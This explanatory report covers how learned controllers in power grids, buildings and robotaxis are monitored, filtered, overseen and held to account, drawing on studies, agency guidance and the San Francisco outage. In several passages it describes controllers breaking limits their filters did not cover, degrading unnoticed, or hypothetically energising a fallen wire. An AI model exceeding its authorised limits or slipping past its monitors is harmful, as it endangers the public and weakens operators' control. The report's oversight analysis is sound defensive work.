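| g | Highest voltage after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| 0.5 | 1.040 | 1.045 | 1.0475 |
| 1 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |

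A g of 1 lets the controller raise the voltage straight to the limit, where any unexpected rise will push it over. A g of 0.1 is safer but slows down harmless changes. If the voltage is already too high, at 1.06, h is −0.01, and with g at 0.5 the condition requires the voltage to fall to 1.055 or lower.

The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. Suppose the condition allows a voltage of at most 1.04 at the next step, each megavar of reactive power from an inverter raises the voltage by 0.002, and the controller proposes 8 megavars. That would take the voltage from 1.03 to 1.046, so the filter cuts the command to 5. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.004, the filter has to aim for 1.036 and allows only 3. Uncertainty about the model therefore reduces performance even when the model is right.

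Sometimes no available command can keep the system within its limits. If a nearby plant trips and the voltage is about to reach 1.06 per unit, an inverter that can absorb only 5 megavars will bring it down to 1.05, still above the permitted 1.04. The filter can then only make the violation smaller.

### Results on simulated grids and buildings

In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) put a barrier filter around the ordinary controls of two standard test grids. Voltage had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value, and frequency within 0.5 hertz of normal. The filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. The table converts the paper's barrier values into voltages.

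| Disturbance | Without the filter | With the filter | Computing time, average and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 generators, load up 5% | Voltage 0.045 outside the band | Inside the band | 1.6 and 26 ms |
| 4 generators, one trips | Frequency outside the limit | Outside by slightly less | 0.5 and 1.5 ms |
| 10 generators, one trips | Frequency inside the limit | Filter did nothing | 0.1 and 0.6 ms |
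| 10 generators, load up 15% | Voltage 0.11 outside the band | 0.03 outside | 7 and 38 ms |
| 10 generators, load up 20% | Voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds | 0.04 outside, no collapse | 15 and 87 ms |

The filter helped in most of these cases, but it prevented a limit violation in only one. In the others, it ran out of control range. Computing took longest during large voltage swings, when a late correction matters most. Albustami and colleagues also proved two mild cases safe in advance, both with a 2% rise in load. One proof took about eight minutes for a grid of 39 buses. An early attempt to set up the method for 140 buses did not finish in practical time, and real transmission grids have thousands of buses.

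*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a simpler filter that can run inside each inverter. It uses only the local frequency and how fast it is changing, so it needs no communication. After sudden load increases totalling 525 megawatts on a simulated grid, the filters kept frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of normal, which ordinary controls failed to do. But frequency left the permitted range once a filter's response time exceeded about 12 milliseconds, and this happened sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified one. When two inverters reached their power limits, the frequency at one of them also fell below the permitted range.

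Buildings react more slowly, so computing time is rarely a problem. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated a bedroom in Switzerland whose heating had to meet requests from a grid operator, such as using 30% less energy than usual from 6 pm to 4 am. Their filter divides the energy still allowed by the time remaining and keeps the heating valve close to that average, with more leeway early on. The learned controller met every request with the filter but missed some without it, even though it had been penalised for misses in training.

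| One simulated month | Fixed rules | Learned | Learned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (Swiss francs) | 40.75 | 18.07 | 19.42 |
| Energy (kWh) | 134.6 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| Discomfort (degrees outside the comfort range × hours) | 97.1 | 100.6 | 103.6 |

The filter cost 7% more than the learned controller alone but less than half as much as the fixed rules. It guaranteed that the grid operator's request would be met, but not the resident's comfort, which was slightly worse than under either alternative. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, including flying drones. The filter prevented every violation of the limits that engineers had written into it, but the learned controller still broke speed and angle limits that they had left out, so the meaning of "zero violations" depends on which limits a filter covers.

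### Limits that need no prediction

One simple safeguard is to limit how fast a controller can change its output. If a battery controller can change its output by at most 5 megawatts a minute, a 50-megawatt error would take ten minutes to develop, which gives an operator time to stop it. A rate limit also slows correct responses, so it would be a poor choice for a battery that has to stop a fall in grid frequency within seconds. The controller can still swing its output up and down within the limit, so engineers may also need to cap the number of reversals per hour.

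A list of permitted actions works well on small systems. The four-section feeder has a breaker and four switches, which makes 32 combinations of open and closed. With four possible fault locations, there are 128 cases, which an engineer could check by hand. With 50 switches, there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so engineers have to write general rules instead.

In *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) describes a vendor's demonstration in which an operator told an AI system to open a disconnector in a simulated substation. The system refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. Software had extracted this rule from the utility's written procedures, so no engineer had to program it. This saves work, but an extraction error would silently remove a safeguard, so the utility should still check every rule and keep the physical interlock.

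Engineers can restrict what a learning algorithm may change in a process plant. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) limits reinforcement learning to adjusting the numbers in a fixed operating recipe and its simple controllers. In simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor, the tuned recipe came close to optimal control, and staff could read it before using it.

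In a home heating trial, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) used a fixed rule that blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C, whichever controller proposed it. The rule limits only the setting, so the house could still get colder than that if the heat pump failed.

When one controller manages many sites, engineers can limit how many act at once. If a grid has 300 megawatts in reserve and each cooling plant can change its demand by 20 megawatts, 15 plants acting together could use up the reserve. A cap of ten plants would leave 100 megawatts for other problems. A central server could issue ten permits, and a plant without one would keep its present setting. The cap restricts the controller's commands but not each site's own protection systems, so it would not have kept the Virginia data centres connected.

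Permits should also expire. If each lasts 15 minutes unless the server renews it, a site that loses its connection cannot follow an old instruction all night. Engineers should stagger the expiry times to avoid a rebound peak.

Finally, the system can return to conventional automation when the learned controller performs badly. Suppose the monitor normally intervenes in 2 of every 1,000 decisions, and the system reverts if the monitor intervenes 10 or more times in a block of 1,000. If interventions are independent, a healthy controller would trigger a reversion by chance in about 1 block in 20,000. A controller whose true rate had risen to 15 per 1,000 would trigger one in 93% of blocks. Drift detection can also trigger a reversion before the controller's proposals become unsafe.

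### A monitor that shares the controller's mistakes

A monitor is much less useful if it relies on the same faulty information as the controller. If the voltage meter in the earlier example reads 0.02 too low, a true voltage of 1.05 reads as 1.03. The filter then allows the reading to rise to 1.04, which brings the true voltage to 1.06. A wrong model causes similar problems, even for a formally verified controller, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns.

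On the feeder, a switch that falsely reports "open" misleads both the controller and the check. If shared causes like this let an unsafe action through once in 5,000 restorations, the overall rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000, and the utility misses its target of 1 in 10,000.

The best remedy is to give the monitor different information. A sensor on the blades of the switch would detect a broken linkage that a sensor on its motor would miss. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for combining different algorithms or kinds of sensing, and *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants to support diverse designs. A wider margin also helps, but only if errors are no larger than the engineers assumed.

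A monitor that shares a learned controller's sensors can still stop the controller from making bad choices on good data, and such choices are hard to rule out by testing. The utility can count that benefit in its safety case, but it should not count the monitor as protection against bad data.

### Interventions that nobody notices

In the microgrid tests, the backup returned control to the neural network after 7 to 19 steps on average, or roughly 22 to 61 milliseconds, which is too brief for an operator to notice. If the neural network slowly got worse, the backup would step in more often, but the voltage would still look normal, just as the level in the leaking tank did.

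The system therefore has to record each intervention, including what the controller proposed and what the equipment did instead. Malik's software counts its vetoes, and Malik treats a high count as a sign that the controller is poorly suited to the grid's limits. Jäger and colleagues note that barrier filters can chatter, meaning they make rapid corrections back and forth. For these filters, a count can mislead, and the total size of the corrections is more informative.

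Routine interventions should go on the daily review list rather than trigger alarms. The operator needs an alarm when the system has switched to its backup and stayed there, because that changes what the equipment can do next. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest displays that distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe operation, which would help operators see this change.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

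A car can usually stop, which gives its controller a safe fallback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses this in a simulator, where a filter checks that the car could still stop after each proposed action, and the car had no safety violations. A chemical plant can often shut off its steam, but a power grid has no equivalent fallback, because customers need power continuously and disconnecting equipment changes the flows and voltages everywhere else.

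This is a serious objection to any design whose fallback is simply to switch off, but a weaker one to a design whose fallback keeps operating with more limited goals.

| Controller that fails | What happens if it switches off | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Battery holding a city's power line at 950 MW | The flow jumps to as much as 1,030 MW, above the line's limit | Hold the present output and call the operator |
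| Solar inverter absorbing reactive power | The voltage rises, as it did in Spain | Follow a fixed local rule for voltage |
| Heating in an occupied building | The building gets cold | Use the ordinary thermostat |
| Feeder restoration, halfway through | Some customers stay without power | Stop switching and call the dispatcher |

The feeder is the easiest of these, because the breaker has already cut off the fault. Stopping lengthens the outage but usually adds no new danger. The battery can hold its output only while it has charge, so its learned controller must never use the energy that the fallback needs. Engineers can write this requirement as a barrier. Holding 80 megawatts for half an hour takes 40 megawatt-hours, so h would be the stored energy minus 40 megawatt-hours. The filter would then protect the operator's time to respond just as it protects a voltage limit.

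A fallback that never runs may have a hidden failure. Running the conventional controller for an hour each week would test it under real conditions and show whether it can still cope after changes to the grid. If a shared cloud service fails, the sites that rely on it should switch to their fallbacks at staggered times.

In severe disturbances, every option may break some limit. In Albustami and colleagues' worst case, the filter let the voltage leave its permitted band but prevented a collapse, which would have been worse. Designers can rank the limits beforehand, for instance by choosing a few seconds of low voltage rather than disconnecting customers, and disconnecting some customers rather than losing the whole grid. If they cannot find a fallback that would work in the time available, the learned controller should only give advice.

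## When must a person approve an automatic action, and who answers for it?

When a learned controller only gives advice, a person decides each time whether to follow it. There are other ways to divide decisions between people and automation, and the same options exist for controllers that use fixed logic.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody responds | Who mainly answers for a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
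| Approval before each action | Nothing | The person who approved it, if they had the time and information to judge |
| A time window for a veto | The system acts | The owner who chose the window, and the operator if the warning reached them |
| Authority granted in advance, within limits | The system acts | Whoever set the limits |
| Review afterwards | The system has already acted | The owner, who has to find the error and correct it |

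Most systems combine these. Relays, for example, act on authority that engineers grant in advance through the settings, and engineers review the trips afterwards.

### Choosing an arrangement

Approval and veto windows work only if a person can notice the request, understand it, decide and reply before the action is due. The time needed includes any wait for a busy operator. If it exceeds the time available, the owner has to authorize the action in advance or do without it.

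If there is enough time, approval and a veto window give the same result whenever the person replies. They differ when nobody does. Suppose a share q of the proposed actions is wrong, a wrong action costs W, and missing a right one costs L. When nobody replies, approval costs (1 − q) × L on average and a veto window costs q × W. Approval is therefore the better choice when

q × W > (1 − q) × L

If 1 in 200 proposed actions is wrong, requiring a person's approval is better when a wrong action does more than 199 times as much harm as missing a right one. Sending power into a fallen wire beside a house could easily be that harmful, but wasting some steam would not.

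Being able to undo an action affects W only if somebody would notice the mistake and reverse it before it did harm. An operator can reopen a switch in seconds but cannot undo an electric shock. Review afterwards is enough by itself only where mistakes do little damage or cause it slowly.

The times in this table that do not come from earlier examples are rough estimates.

| Action | Time available | Time a person needs | Can it be undone? | Suitable arrangement |
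|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip | About a tenth of a second | A quarter of a second just to press a button | Usually, by reclosing the line | Advance authority, then review |
| Feeder restoration | Minutes, while customers wait | 2 to 5 minutes | The switching can, an injury cannot | Advance authority to isolate the fault, approval before re-energising |
| Plant set-point change | About 15 minutes | 1 or 2 minutes | Usually, if the plant is well within its limits | Approval during a trial, then advance authority |
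| City-wide demand reduction | Hours | 10 to 30 minutes | The event can, harm to a resident cannot | Approval of the event, with limits and a veto in each home |

On the feeder, opening the switches on either side of a fault adds little danger because the line is already dead. Closing the tie switch is more dangerous because it sends power towards places where people may be. But the usual reliability index gives the utility a reason to skip a human check before closing it. If a dispatcher's check added two minutes to a four-minute restoration, the outage would pass the five-minute threshold and the feeder's reported interruptions would quadruple. A regulator who wants the check should also count momentary interruptions, so that the utility does not look worse for making it.

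At the plant, approval becomes impractical as the number of controllers grows. One controller that proposes a change every 15 minutes needs 96 approvals a day, which an operator can manage. Twenty of them together would need an approval every 45 seconds.

A demand reduction avoids that problem because one approval covers every thermostat in the programme. The person approving it should see how many homes the reduction affects, how large the rebound could be and how hot the homes may get. If a sudden shortage leaves only seconds to respond, fixed-logic load shedding has to act instead.

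### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies told owners to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop, citing safety and delays. They urged caution with AI that directly influences control, "as problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". One of the agencies, the NSA, summarised the advice more narrowly as putting a person in the loop for critical decisions (NSA, 2025).

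In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also advise owners to log each AI component's inputs and outputs, set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in.

If the advice means approving each action, nobody can follow it at machine speed. The neural network on the simulated microgrid chose a new setting every 3.2 milliseconds. People can only set its limits and backup beforehand and review its record afterwards. The word "limit" in the advice can be read to allow this, but a strict reader could take it to rule out learned control at such speeds.

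A strict reading of the guidance would restrict the power grid little today, because fixed logic already handles the fastest actions and the guidance is mainly about machine learning. It would restrict slower processes more. The Yokkaichi controller, for example, moved valves without approval after six months of giving advice, though it had the kind of fallbacks the agencies ask for. The guidance would be easier to apply if it separated actions by speed and by whether they can be undone.

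Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) offer a version of that in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They accept full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, provided the design includes safeguards. They would have a person supervise steady operation, with the power to override, and approve service restoration before it begins. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether these assignments work, but they fit the time and reversibility of the examples above fairly well.

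### When approval becomes the bottleneck

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that began with a substation fire hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some replies and added to congestion. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage.

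The cars coped fairly well at first, and remote checks increasingly overloaded the system towards evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each need one confirmation for every 50 minutes of driving, and remote staff can answer 12 requests a minute. When every car is moving, 16 requests arrive each minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 200 cars are stuck and the other 600 generate 12 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 17 minutes for an answer. If each car needed confirmation half as often, at most 8 requests would arrive each minute and there would be almost no queue.

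According to a filing by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it, so up to 64 stops may have required retrieval. Not every stop was a wait for approval. Waymo told the regulator that ordinary traffic caused some of them, and that it could not always tell whether remote help had been necessary.

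The city's records show the harm more clearly. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The first human bottleneck had created a second one at the hotline. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, so the suspension did not immediately clear the streets.

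Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calling this an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a software fault in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the company may have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when they exceeded its staff's capacity. Smith also noticed cars blocking one another. In that case the order of the replies matters, because a car that has received its confirmation still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for its own.

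It is sensible for one car at one junction to request help, but the power cut made many cars request it at once, just as a single voltage dip made many data centres disconnect at once. A car waiting in a traffic lane is not in a safe state. If a person must approve each action beforehand, there must be either enough staff for the busiest hour or a place where the system can wait without doing harm.

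Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars need not contact remote staff at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The cars act on authority granted in advance instead of waiting for approval. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check at junctions where something else is wrong. It would be sensible to exclude junctions where police are directing traffic and to end the authority when the power returns.

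Electric utilities could run into the same problem. If a storm causes 30 feeder faults in an hour and a dispatcher needs four minutes to approve each restoration, approving them all takes two hours. At the end of the first hour, the last feeder in the queue still has an hour to wait. The dispatcher could approve a hospital's feeder first, but only if the software shows which request is for that feeder.

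### What the law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties of sellers and users of such systems include documentation, monitoring in service and incident reporting. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. It does require a design that lets people oversee the system, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. Under the Act, the overseers need suitable training and authority, and they should be able to stop the system safely and know about automation bias.

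None of this requires a person to approve each action. Authority granted in advance could satisfy the oversight duty if someone can monitor the system and intervene. A correction that lasts 60 milliseconds is over before a person can react, so they could only intervene before the next one.

The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an ordinary relay is not AI under the Act. The learned feeder controller is harder to classify. A malfunction could endanger people, which suggests it is a safety component. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect equipment or people and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A vendor could argue that restoring supply does not fit that description.

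The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An owner should confirm the date in the current text before planning around it. The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in service when the duties took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. For a learned controller, this raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

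In North America, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the cybersecurity of the bulk grid. Tom Alrich, a commentator on the standards, writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. He also argues that they do not apply to a language model that only advises an authorised operator, because the model has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. If he is right, this leaves a gap, since an operator could act on the advice within a minute and the standards would treat that as an ordinary human decision.

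If a learned relay tripped a healthy line, NERC's other standards would still count the trip as a misoperation and require the owner to look for the cause. But that duty begins after the mistake, and the standards do not specify what evidence would justify installing the relay.

### Who signs for the limits

If nobody approved an action, the people who gave the system its authority are responsible for it. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and they want owners, vendors and other contractors to agree on their roles beforehand. They also advise owners to keep control over switching AI features off, and to require vendors to report signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

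Requiring approval can also put the blame in the wrong place. An operator who must approve a request every 45 seconds has little control but is logged as the person who approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they could barely influence. It would be fairer for a named engineer to sign the limits on automatic action, with an expiry date and a new signature after each retraining. The operator would then answer for the decisions they had time to make.

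### Reconstructing an action nobody saw

Suppose the learned feeder controller closes the tie switch at 3 am and sends power into a fallen wire, because switch B reported "open" while its contacts were still touching. Nobody was watching. An investigator would need a record like this:

| What to record | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Readings the controller received, with the time of each | Switch B reported "open" |
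| Model version, settings and network diagram in use | Whether the same inputs lead to the same decision again |
| Every proposed action, including rejected ones | Whether the proposal or the safety check was at fault |
| Limits in force and who signed them | Whether the controller stayed within its authority |
| Commands sent and the equipment's response | When the tie switch closed and what current followed |
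| Messages to people and their replies | Whether a dispatcher could have stopped it |
| Measurements that the controller did not use | Whether switch B was really open |

The devices' clocks have to be closely synchronized. A relay can clear a fault in 60 milliseconds, so if two clocks differ by a second, an effect may appear in the log before its cause. The AI also needs its own identity in the log, as CISA recommends, or its commands may look like those of the operator whose account it uses.

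Swidey, who founded a company that sells AI decision-making frameworks and so has a commercial interest, argues that the record must hold the inputs, decision logic and output as they were at the time, in a form nobody can alter. An explanation written later is not enough, because the company may have retrained the model three times before an auditor asks about the decision. Swidey is writing about AI that sorts security alerts, but the argument applies equally well to automatic control.

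Keeping the exact model and inputs behind a neural network's decision lets engineers run the decision again and change one reading to see whether the outcome changes. This is more useful than a full trace of the calculation, which would be thousands of numbers that nobody could interpret. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the record must also include its original output.

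The record should also include cases where the system did not act. Swidey describes a tool that reduces 10,000 daily security events to 500 alerts, and asks what happened to the other 9,500. The equivalent on the feeder is a night when the controller could have restored power to two sections but did not.

Limited storage is rarely a good reason not to keep records. A cooling controller that reads 2,000 sensors every five minutes, at 8 bytes a reading, produces about 1.7 gigabytes a year. The microgrid controller makes 27 million decisions a day, so its owner might keep only the last few minutes of records and save them permanently whenever the backup takes over, much as relays already record faults.

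It is unclear how many utilities could produce such a record. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes one expert who thinks most of them could not work out what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement rather than an audit result, but it is plausible given how new the tools are.

New York may provide better evidence. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at electric, gas and water utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the inquiry as an audit, but the order contains no findings about the utilities' records. The utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI and disclose their policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with common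 governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The inventories will be most useful if they separate AI that acts from AI that advises, since the uses known so far range from customer service to predicting outages. The commission could also pick one past decision at each utility and ask the utility to reconstruct it in full. That would test the expert's claim directly, whereas a written policy might show only that the utility intends to keep records.

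Outsiders may also need access to the records. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo did not disclose how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later published a few totals but claimed the details were confidential. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency wants the location and duration of each stop so the city can plan for emergencies. The agency has a good case because the stops happened on public roads and its staff had to deal with them.

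### Should AI agents ever control the bulk grid?

Alrich's answer, in the Energy Central article, is never. Alrich argues that people accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before using it and rely on the supplier to fix or disclose serious problems. A large language model meets neither condition. Nobody can read its internal workings to rule out that it will wrongly detect an emergency and disconnect a line. If it does, the supplier can block that particular behaviour but cannot be sure it won't return in a slightly different form.

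This is a strong argument against letting a language model operate circuit breakers, and CISA and its partners also advise against using such models for safety decisions. But Alrich also says the grid needs complete certainty, which no existing protection provides. Relays regularly misoperate, and the grid keeps running because engineers plan for such errors. The argument is also weaker against a small neural network with fixed weights, because engineers can sometimes prove limits on its outputs, and weaker still if fixed logic checks every command.

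Sharma and Pursiainen argue for bounded autonomy, which would give systems more autonomy only where people can monitor them, interrupt them and take back control in time, and where people keep authority over high-consequence decisions. They expect AI to do badly in situations unlike its training, but add that stress and information overload also impair human judgement in a crisis, so putting a person in charge is not necessarily safer.

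Their position is the better general rule because it allows different answers for a cooling plant and a transmission line. But an owner still has to show that the limits are tight enough and that a person could take over in time, which is the hardest part. Nobody has yet shown this for language-model agents with direct control of the bulk grid, so Alrich's ban is a sensible default for now.

Alrich worries much less about AI that only advises, unless operators follow it blindly. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even careful experts will sometimes accept bad advice. If operators approve 99 suggestions out of 100 within a few seconds, the software is in practice running that part of the grid. Its owner should set the same limits and keep the same records as they would for software that acts alone.
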